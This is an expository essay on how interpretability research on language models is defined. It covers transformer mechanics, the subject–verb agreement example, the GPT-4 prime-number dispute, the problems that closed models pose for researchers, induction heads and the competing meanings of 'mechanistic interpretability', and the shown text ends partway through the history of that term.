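# What counts as interpretability research on language models

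## Language models and what a researcher can observe of them

Interpretability research on language models is the study of why these models produce the output they do. A language model is a computer program, built as a large network of arithmetic operations, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who wants to know why a model gives one word a higher probability than another therefore has to investigate the model, much as they would a natural object.

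The scope of "interpretability" is unsettled. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines it as research that aims to understand the mechanisms underlying a model's behaviour, and includes work done without examining a network's internals. To judge whether this definition is too broad, a reader needs to know roughly how language models work, how developers train them, and how much of this an outsider can observe.

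### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take two or more. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested models for which "admire" was one token and "admires" was two, so they had to analyse such verbs separately.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is usually combined with information about the token's position. Each token's list is the starting value of a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The network's layers are stacked, and each adds something to every token's sum.

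Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) both add to the sum. An attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position to work out a set of proportions, then adds a mixture of information from those positions, in those proportions, to the current sum. An MLP works on one position at a time. It converts the sum into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and converts the result back to the original length. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of the longer list, although *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the term can refer to a single dimension of any activation. Because an MLP uses information from only one position, only attention can carry information from one word to another. In "The keys to the cabinet", any information about "keys" that the model uses to predict the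 next word must have reached the position of "cabinet" through attention heads.

Write *h*ₗ for the running sums after layer *l*. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez and colleagues give the work of one layer as

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ),

where *h*′ₗ is the sum once the attention heads have made their additions. Applied layer after layer, the formula makes the final sum equal to the embedding plus everything that any component has added on the way.

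To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final sum at the last position by another table, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a token with logit *z* is *e*ᶻ divided by the total of such terms over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one probability by another cancels that total, so the ratio between the probabilities of "are" and "is" depends only on the gap between their logits. If the logit for "are" is higher by 2, "are" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as "is". With the normalisation held fixed, this gap is the sum of separate contributions, including a positive or negative amount from each head and each MLP. This additivity is a large part of why transformers are comparatively easy to analyse.

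Strictly speaking, the language model only computes the probabilities. A separate procedure then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

This computation involves two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the entries of the tables and matrices. They stay the same for every text, and a "2.7-billion-parameter model" has 2.7 billion of them. The activations, which make up the model's internal state, are the values that the network computes for each text, such as the running sums and the outputs of the neurons.

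### How training produces a model

Before training, the weights are random. The training program takes passages from a large body of text, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. The usual loss is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Psycholinguists call −log *P* for a single word its surprisal. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which give surprisal in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of ten. After each batch of text, the program takes a training step, shifting all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

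The choices that go into this process (the layout of the network, the text, the training method) are the model's design features. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, including the initial weights and the order in which the text arrives. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and can behave differently. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, so that researchers can later test the model as it was at that step. The PolyPythia models, which Michaelov and Arnett used, include ten seeds for each of several sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with checkpoints throughout training.

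The long first stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which only continues text. Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a procedure scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released its Olmo 3 models at several of these stages. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists base models, "instruct" models and "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning. The later stages change a model's probabilities, so the choice of stage affects what a study can claim. Von der Malsburg and Padó used only base models because they wanted to know what training on next-word prediction produces by itself.

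### What an outsider gets to see

At the lowest level of access, a researcher can only send text to a model and receive text back. Google's Gemini 3 models appear to have offered only this by August 2026. Google had added a feature for reading token probabilities a year earlier, but a developer posting as J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. A second thread on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message that indicates the same thing. These are users' reports, and Google could restore the feature at any time.

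Language models are awkward to study from their text output alone. A commercial product may surround the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, and the researcher sees only the output of the whole system. A researcher can ask the product whether "are" or "is" is correct, but that tests its ability to answer questions about grammar, not its tendency to write grammatically. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that the question format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

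Some providers return probabilities along with the text. In spring 2026, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, obtained log probabilities from GPT-5.4 for up to 20 top-ranked tokens at each position, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. If "are" and "is" are both among those tokens, a researcher can compare their probabilities. With a rarer verb, one of the forms may well be missing from the list, and then the researcher can't compare them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, from the early 2020s, that would report the probability of a token the user chose.

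That restriction disappears once a developer publishes the weights together with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the architecture and the code to run them. One current example is Tencent's Hy3, which has 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active for any one token, and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open*. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probability of any token after any text, record every activation, and alter activations in the middle of a computation to see how the output changes. Hardware is the remaining obstacle, since few university groups can run a model of Hy3's size, though in the United States the National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

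Even a model's complete weights contain no record of how it was trained. A researcher who wants to study training needs the data, the code and the checkpoints, which a few developers also release. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of November 2026, announced five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with their data and code and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Anyone can resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed. In 80% of the Olmicro models' layers, a recurrent component, which carries a compressed summary forward from token to token, replaces attention, so the models are not pure transformers. Larger models have been released with the same materials, including the K2 Horizon family from Abu Dhabi, which goes up to 375 billion parameters and which CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*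 covered in September 2026.

### "The keys to the cabinet are"

One small behaviour can be used to compare all the kinds of research called interpretability. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and look at the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In English the verb agrees with the head of its subject, here the plural "keys", so "are" is correct. But the noun next to the verb is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call this kind of noun an attractor, because a noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number draws people into mistakes. People asked to continue "the key to the cabinets" often say "are", an effect that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) traces to experiments by Bock and Miller in 1991.

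Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this sentence to explain their tests of an older type of network. They wanted sentences with attractors because most sentences are too easy. In the English Wikipedia, 95% of subject–verb pairs have no attractor between them, according to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would nearly always be right. After "The keys to the cabinet", that model would choose "is", and so would a model that went by word frequency, because "is" is more common than "are". A model that gives "are" the higher probability has matched the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer "cabinet".

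It may still have done so crudely, since matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence would also produce "are". Researchers therefore use large sets of sentences that vary one element at a time. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), for instance, uses 2,800 sentence pairs with zero to three attractors. It then replaces the real subject nouns with the invented words "wug" and "wugs", so that a model cannot succeed by having seen the noun and verb together before.

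Suppose a model does prefer "are". One can ask quite different things about that fact:

- Does it do so dependably, across many sentences of this kind?
- Does it do so better than another model?
- What in its training or its architecture made it so?
- Does the preference become more reliable as models get larger?
- Is there a general grammatical ability behind this result and others like it?
- Where inside the network is the number of the subject held?
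- Which components use that information to raise "are" above "is"?

Researchers use probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to study where the number is held. They also look for circuits, the sets of components they think are responsible for a behaviour, to learn which parts of the model use the number.

People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. When Google introduced a feature that gives developers the probabilities of the chosen token and its main rivals, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, told them that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". For the cabinet sentence, these probabilities would show that "are" was ahead and by how much, but they could be the same whether the model had identified the subject, picked the first noun or memorised the phrase. These three methods can lead to different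 verbs in an unfamiliar sentence, so a reader who took the probabilities for an explanation could wrongly predict what the model would do there.

The label "interpretability" matters because it tells readers what kind of claim to expect, but researchers currently use it for several kinds. Michaelov and Arnett compared only output probabilities, across sentence types and training checkpoints, and they argue that this can explain behaviour without any analysis of the network's internals. Barez and colleagues use "behavioural interpretability" for work that studies a model through its inputs and outputs, and "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines its internal computations. Two papers on the cabinet sentence could therefore both have "interpretability" in their titles, even if one shows when in training the preference for "are" appears and the other shows which attention heads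 produce it.

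## The definition of model interpretability, and how it differs from evaluation and comparison

Michaelov and colleagues asked which conclusions a scientist can safely draw from a closed model, one that outsiders can only send text to and receive text from. The answer depends on what the scientist is trying to find out, so they sorted research on language models by goal into model evaluation, model comparison and model interpretability.

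### Three goals of research

Model evaluation covers every empirical test of what a model does with a particular input. This includes benchmarks and tests with no right answer, such as whether a model told that someone likes yellow tends to say that the person drives a school bus. In model comparison, researchers evaluate two or more models and look for similarities and differences, so a comparison can be no more reliable than the evaluations it is based on.

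Model interpretability, in the authors' words, is research "with the goal of understanding the mechanisms underlying language model behavior". They leave "mechanism" undefined and instead describe the work they mean to include:

- studies of whether a behaviour, such as better performance, comes from a particular design feature, such as the architecture or the training data;
- research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data or computation, together with research on the broader capabilities that underlie other behaviours;
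- analysis of internal states, including the study of single neurons, probing and the search for circuits.

In the earlier example, evaluation means testing how reliably a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Comparison means running the same test on a second model to see which does better. Interpretability includes asking whether the preference came from the training data, whether it gets stronger as models get larger, whether it reflects a general grammatical ability, or which attention heads produce it.

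All three goals involve claims about more than the runs already made. The claim may be as modest as saying that the same model will do about as well on similar data tomorrow, or it may concern language models in general. Someone who uses a model to find a mathematical proof and then checks the proof makes no such claim, nor does someone who shows only that a model once produced a harmful reply. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models for both purposes. They also concede that some research, such as studies of how people interact with chatbots, does not fit neatly into their scheme.

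### The works cited as examples

The table lists the works that Michaelov and colleagues cite for each kind of interpretability research, with the subject of each.

| Kind of research | Work cited | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Design features | Penedo and colleagues (2024), *The FineWeb Datasets* | A pretraining dataset made from web pages |
| Design features | Yang and colleagues (2024), *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* | Efficient training for an alternative to standard attention |
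| Design features | Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | A gate added to the attention heads |
| Design features | Yue and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* | What reinforcement learning adds to a base model |
| Scaling laws and capabilities | Kaplan and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | How loss depends on size, data and computation |
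| Scaling laws and capabilities | Wei and colleagues (2022), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Abilities reported only in larger models |
| Scaling laws and capabilities | Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* | Whether the choice of metric creates such abilities |
| Scaling laws and capabilities | Wu and Lo (2024), *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Performance that changes direction as models grow |
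| Scaling laws and capabilities | Liu and colleagues (2025), *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | A cause of scaling laws in how models store features |
| Scaling laws and capabilities | Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* | Stages of behaviour during training |
| Scaling laws and capabilities | Cai and colleagues (2025), *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* | Scaling laws that include unobserved abilities |
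| Internal states | Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), *Mechanistic?* | A review, cited in place of individual studies |

The design-feature examples may surprise readers who think of interpretability as looking inside a network. Penedo and colleagues built a dataset, and Qiu and colleagues modified an architecture. Such work usually aims to produce better models, and I doubt many people who do it would call themselves interpretability researchers.

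These examples show that the definition is ambiguous. It starts with the researcher's goal, so a study meant only to produce a better dataset would seem not to count. But the description of design-feature work is based on whether the study asks if a particular feature caused a particular behaviour. If researchers train two models that differ only in how they filtered the text, and one model does better, they have answered that question whatever their goal was. Classifying studies by the question they answer is also more practical, because readers can identify the question but can only guess at the researchers' motives. This rule does include studies that show that a feature matters without showing how, and whether such a study has found a mechanism depends on how one defines "mechanism".

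### The prime-number test

In a 2023 dispute, researchers moved from evaluation to comparison to explanation within a few weeks, and many readers confused the three. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered developers a March and a June 2023 version of each. The researchers asked all four versions 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told them to reason step by step, an instruction known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

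Each of these percentages is an evaluation. The statement that GPT-4 did far worse in June than in March is a comparison, and it is correct for these 500 questions. Neither the evaluations nor the comparison explains why GPT-4's performance changed.

Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may have lost accuracy between March and June because it had stopped following the instruction to reason. In March, its replies averaged 821.2 characters and included working. The reply to whether 17077 was prime gave the square root, a list of the smaller primes and a check of whether any of them divided the number. In June, the replies averaged 3.8 characters, and the reply for 17077 was just "No".

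In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. They tried the four versions on 500 composite numbers from the same range, roughly 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, and they excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. GPT-4 went from calling almost every number prime in its March version to calling almost every number composite in its June version, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

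A little algebra shows why the original test could not reveal this. Let *p* be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and *c* the share of composites that it calls prime. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

(*p* + 1 − *c*) / 2.

If a model's answers do not depend on the number, *c* equals *p* and the accuracy is 50%, whatever the value of *p*. Chen and colleagues measured only *p*, which fell from 0.976 to 0.024. If *c* fell by the same amount, GPT-4's ability to tell primes from composites did not change.

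Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March transcripts. For 19997, GPT-4 had listed the possible prime divisors up to 139 and then wrote that none divided it, without doing the divisions. They confirmed that the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning. But the March reasoning had not tested whether numbers were prime either, so losing it could hardly have removed an ability to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation was that GPT-4's default answer had changed. If so, the June version should do well on composites, which could not be predicted from the original scores alone. They tested this by changing the input to composites. They also claimed that none of the four versions could really test whether a number was prime, which is a claim about a capability and so belongs to interpretability under Michaelov and colleagues' definition. To explain why the default changed, they speculated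 that OpenAI might have fine-tuned one version on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites. That would attribute the behaviour to a design feature, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) quotes Zou as saying that he and his colleagues did not know how the architecture or the training data had changed.

An extended version of the study gives better support for Chen and colleagues' explanation on another task. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 7, which leads to 49, 97, 130, 10 and 1. The researchers asked the models to count happy numbers, with and without the chain-of-thought instruction. Without it, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With it, the scores were 83.6% and 35.2%. The instruction raised the score by 56.6 percentage points in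 March but only 3.2 in June, so the fall in the score with the instruction came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to it. Most of the time, the June version answered that there was just one happy number. The hollow reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the prime-number transcripts therefore did not show how step-by-step reasoning affected GPT-4's performance on other tasks.

The study's programming test shows that researchers can sometimes check an explanation directly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Chen and colleagues noticed that the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks, so they removed the non-code text and ran the tests again. The June score rose to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%. The formatting explained the fall, though why GPT-4 had added it remained unknown.

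### Why closed models get in the way

Michaelov and colleagues cite the prime-number dispute as an example of what they call the versioning problem. Researchers who draw conclusions about a model from tests assume that its name will keep referring to the same system. This assumption often fails for closed models. A provider can change a model without announcing it, roll out the change to some users before others, or redirect a general name to a newer version. Michaelov and colleagues counted three dated versions of GPT-4o alone when they wrote. Some products also adapt to each user's past conversations. Even a version that never changes can become unavailable. Nobody can repeat Chen and colleagues' tests of two GPT-3.5 versions, because neither version is still available.

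The versioning problem affects evaluation, comparison and interpretability. A provider could reduce it by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and assuring users that it had done so. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. An open-weight model stays fixed as long as someone keeps a copy, though differences in hardware and software can still alter its output a little. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns about psychological research and recommend that psychologists prioritize open models.

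The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of telling whether the language model or another part of a commercial product produced a behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model alone. If a chatbot multiplies correctly and a researcher cannot see whether it has a calculator, the result is no evidence about the language model's arithmetic. The procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities can also greatly change the text, and providers generally do not disclose it.

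If the provider kept the whole product stable, researchers could still evaluate it and compare it with other products, but they could not reliably infer why it behaved as it did. A consumer choosing a chatbot may need only evaluation and comparison. With open weights, a researcher can run the language model on its own, and so can evaluate and compare it reliably. To work out how the other parts of a product contribute to its behavior, the researcher needs open versions of those parts too.

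The insufficient information problem would remain even if a closed product were stable and contained only a language model. Text output shows only the continuation the system produced, and many questions concern the ones it did not produce. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely continuation, but leaves would make a workable pillow, unlike water. A model that gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" has captured something about the physical world, even if its most probable word is "clothes". A researcher who sees only text cannot compare these probabilities. Asking the chatbot for them does not help, because the numbers it writes need not match the ones the model computes.

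Free text is also hard to score because many different replies can be correct. Every automatic scoring method, from string matching to grading by a second model, makes systematic errors, and human graders have biases too.

The weights of both GPT-4 versions would have made the prime-number dispute much easier to settle. For each number *n*, a researcher could have computed

*d*(*n*) = *z*ᵧₑₛ(*n*) − *z*ₙₒ(*n*),

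the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the point where the model gives its answer. If a version can tell primes from composites, the average gap is larger for primes. If only the default answer changes between versions, both averages shift by about the same amount. If the ability itself disappears, the two averages move together. Percentages of correct answers on primes alone cannot separate these cases.

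Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts on the two kinds of access come out as follows.

| Problem | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Threatens evaluation, comparison and interpretability | Resolved if researchers identify and keep the version they used |
| Credit assignment | Threatens evaluation, comparison and interpretability of the language model | Resolved for evaluating and comparing the language model itself |
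| Insufficient information | Can suffice for simple text scores; limits most other work and rules out analysis of internal states | Sufficient for evaluation and comparison, and for many interpretability questions |

Published research often requires access to a model's weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required this access.

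### Behavioural and mechanistic work

In their overview figure, Michaelov and colleagues divide interpretability into behavioural and mechanistic research, as Barez and colleagues do. This division does not match the three kinds of work in the definition. All analysis of internal states is mechanistic in this sense, but research on design features and scaling can be either. Kaplan and colleagues related loss to model size without examining activations, whereas Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of scaling laws in how networks represent features. Among the design studies, Qiu and colleagues studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Finding them requires looking at what the attention heads compute.

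Open weights are not sufficient for one large class of behavioural questions, although the figure rates them as sufficient for behavioural interpretability. Suppose a researcher has the weights of two models, and the first prefers "are" in the cabinet sentence more reliably than the second. The first also has a different architecture and was trained on more text. However precisely the researcher measures the difference in behaviour, they cannot tell from the measurements whether the architecture or the text caused it.

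The paper acknowledges this elsewhere, saying that questions about the role of training data often require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients (the quantities that show how each piece of text pushed the weights during training). Several runs with different random seeds can strengthen the inference. The paper's proposed checklist for authors and reviewers also includes providing enough information about a model's design, including its training data, to rule out a confound. This item applies both to studies that attribute behaviour to a design feature and to studies that explain a model's response to a specific input.

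The access a study needs depends largely on where its proposed cause lies. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about default answers concerned how replies varied with the input, so they could test it with text output from a fixed version of the model. Testing whether certain attention heads carry the grammatical number of "keys" to the verb requires access to the weights. Testing whether the training data produced the preference for "are" requires knowledge of the training, or the means to train new models on different data. Both of these last claims explain a behaviour, but only the claim about attention heads concerns something a researcher can find in the finished network.

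The checklist also makes the distinction between evaluation and interpretability less clear. It counts judgements about whether a model is "generally capable" of a type of task as evaluation, while the definition counts research on capabilities as interpretability. The two are compatible if a capability that summarises scores belongs to evaluation and one that explains them belongs to interpretability. For example, if a paper says a model is good at agreement because it chose the right verb in 95% of sentences, it is restating the scores. A claim that a single grammatical ability accounts for the model's results on verbs, pronouns and questions is about why those results go together, and further tests could show it to be wrong. A paper may use the same word for both.

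### Models that are closed only to outsiders

A developer has the weights, the training data and every past version of its own models, so its staff need not face any of the three problems. It would therefore be false to say that closed models are always unsuitable for interpretability research. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they say they are writing as researchers without inside access.

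Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study of this kind in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model can readily put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how fast each output changes as each input changes. The researchers argue that the activations the tool picks out work somewhat like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for report and deliberate reasoning in the brain. The method needs internal states that Anthropic's customers cannot obtain.

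The study easily meets Michaelov and colleagues' definition of interpretability, but it is less clear how far outsiders can confirm its findings. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the study's authors, while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their queries. This allowed more scrutiny than a reader of the finished paper could apply. However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and questioning an author does not replace running the experiment oneself.

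The proposed checklist includes questions about whether a system is stable and available for external validation, and a privately held model would normally fail on these. As worded, however, the checklist covers only models that the researchers did not train themselves. A laboratory studying its own model could therefore say that the questions do not apply, even though its readers need the answers more than most readers do.

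Outsiders can still apply the Jacobian lens to an open-weight model and see whether they find a similar structure. Finding one would be evidence that the method works and that the structure is not peculiar to Claude, but failing to find one might only mean that the two models differ. Outsiders can also test the public version of Claude for behaviour that the theory predicts, though they may not know exactly which version they are testing or whether it has hidden components. They would need access from Anthropic to check the reported activations in Claude itself.

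## What counts as a mechanism

Michaelov and colleagues define interpretability by its goal of understanding the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, so the scope of their definition depends on what a mechanism is. For work on internal states, they refer readers to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a review of the several meanings of "mechanistic".

Saphra and Wiegreffe take the term "mechanism" from the study of causation, where it means a function that turns the values of some variables (the causes) into the values of others (the effects) in a lawlike way. In the cabinet sentence, the cause might be the grammatical number of "keys" and the effect the difference between the logits for "are" and "is".

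By itself, this definition is too easy to satisfy. A whole language model is a function, and anyone with the weights can write out every step. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, but a list of billions of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand it. At the other extreme, "text goes in and probabilities come out" also describes a function from causes to effects. A researcher who changes "keys" to "key" and sees the model switch from "are" to "is" has found a real causal effect without learning anything about what happens between the input and the output.

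In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places a model's matrix multiplications and hardware at the implementation level, where we already know essentially everything formally. Interpretability researchers who talk about mechanisms usually want an account at the algorithmic level, which is still missing.

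### Induction heads

The best-known account of this kind concerns induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", where each letter is a token, a transformer tends to predict "B" next. In the standard explanation, this prediction depends on two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the running sum, so the sum at each "B" includes the information that an "A" came before it. At the final "A", the head in the later layer, which is the induction head, attends to the positions whose sums include this information, the two "B"s, and raises the logit of the token there.

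Suppose the two "B" positions receive attention scores of 4 and the three "A" positions receive 0. Softmax gives the "B"s a combined share of

2*e*⁴ / (2*e*⁴ + 3),

or about 97% of the attention. Nothing in the procedure depends on which tokens "A" and "B" are, so the same two heads can continue a repeated sequence that never appeared in training.

Researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour rather than by tracing these steps. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, say that earlier work defined the term vaguely because it had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Analysing the weights directly was too complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by what the heads do on repeated sequences. A head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token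 (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They then tried to show that these heads also play a wider role in in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions) and fit the mechanism already found in small models.

The copying test has proved less useful than the prefix-matching test for identifying induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads from a model in order of their copying scores, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads do some copying. The 2025 study therefore identifies induction heads by prefix matching alone. The choice of test partly determines which heads count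 as part of the mechanism, even in this well-studied case.

Experiments also provide good causal evidence that these heads matter. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that disabling only 1% of them substantially reduced in-context learning. Disabling heads generally did more harm when the prompt contained a few worked examples than when it contained none, as expected if the heads help a model use the examples. Blocking only the induction pattern of attention in some of the heads reduced performance about as much as disabling those heads completely. This is stronger evidence than the first result because it connects the effect to what the heads are supposed to do.

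Some researchers go further and require a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output, of which induction heads are only one part. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that this end-to-end definition would also require showing how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B"s to predicting "B". It would exclude most early work on mechanisms, and few researchers have adopted it. But it has a practical point, because someone who knows only about the induction heads cannot tell when other components will outweigh them and make the model predict something else.

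### Four uses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", two based on method and two on community. The narrow technical use covers research, such as Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. It excludes *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), by Clark and colleagues, which found only a correlation between the syntax of sentences and the attention of BERT, an early transformer from Google.

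The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's activations or weights, so Clark and colleagues' study now counts. It still excludes the behavioural tests Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, which rely on pairs of inputs and outputs.

The narrow cultural use depends on who did the research. It covers work by a community that formed around researchers at OpenAI and later Anthropic, and around people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Olsson and colleagues were part of this community. Voita and colleagues, who reported a causal relationship between attention and syntax in 2019, belonged to an older community of language researchers, so this use excludes their study even though they looked inside a network and made a causal claim. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social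 network".

The broad cultural use of "mechanistic interpretability" covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. It is the only use on the list that covers LIME, a 2016 method that explains a single prediction by varying the input and observing the output. What this use excludes depends on what one counts as interpretability. Most people in the field would probably leave out the FineWeb dataset, which Michaelov and colleagues include. If so, even this loosest use is narrower than their "model interpretability", although their definition is the one that mentions mechanisms.

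### How one term came to have four uses

The older community came from natural language processing. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of linguistic structure in neural networks, including Linzen and colleagues' tests of subject–verb agreement. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. The ACL gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. These researchers trained probes, studied attention and single neurons, and argued about whether the correlations they found were causal. A few followed Marr in using "mechanisms" to mean the algorithms inside a network.

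Most machine-learning research at the time was about images, and most interpretability research was about saliency maps. A saliency map shows which pixels of an image most affect a classifier's decision. One common method is to compute the derivative

|∂*s* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

for each pixel *x*ᵢ, where *s* is the score for the chosen category, and to draw the pixels with large values brightly. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but it does not show what the network does with those pixels. Researchers also began to doubt that the maps were reliable. Barez and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that looks much the same when the weights change can't be explaining what the network learned.

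Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his group's work apart from saliency maps. The group was publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image networks that appeared between March 2020 and April 2021. In the first article, the group set out to explain neurons through their weights, which was a new approach in computer vision.

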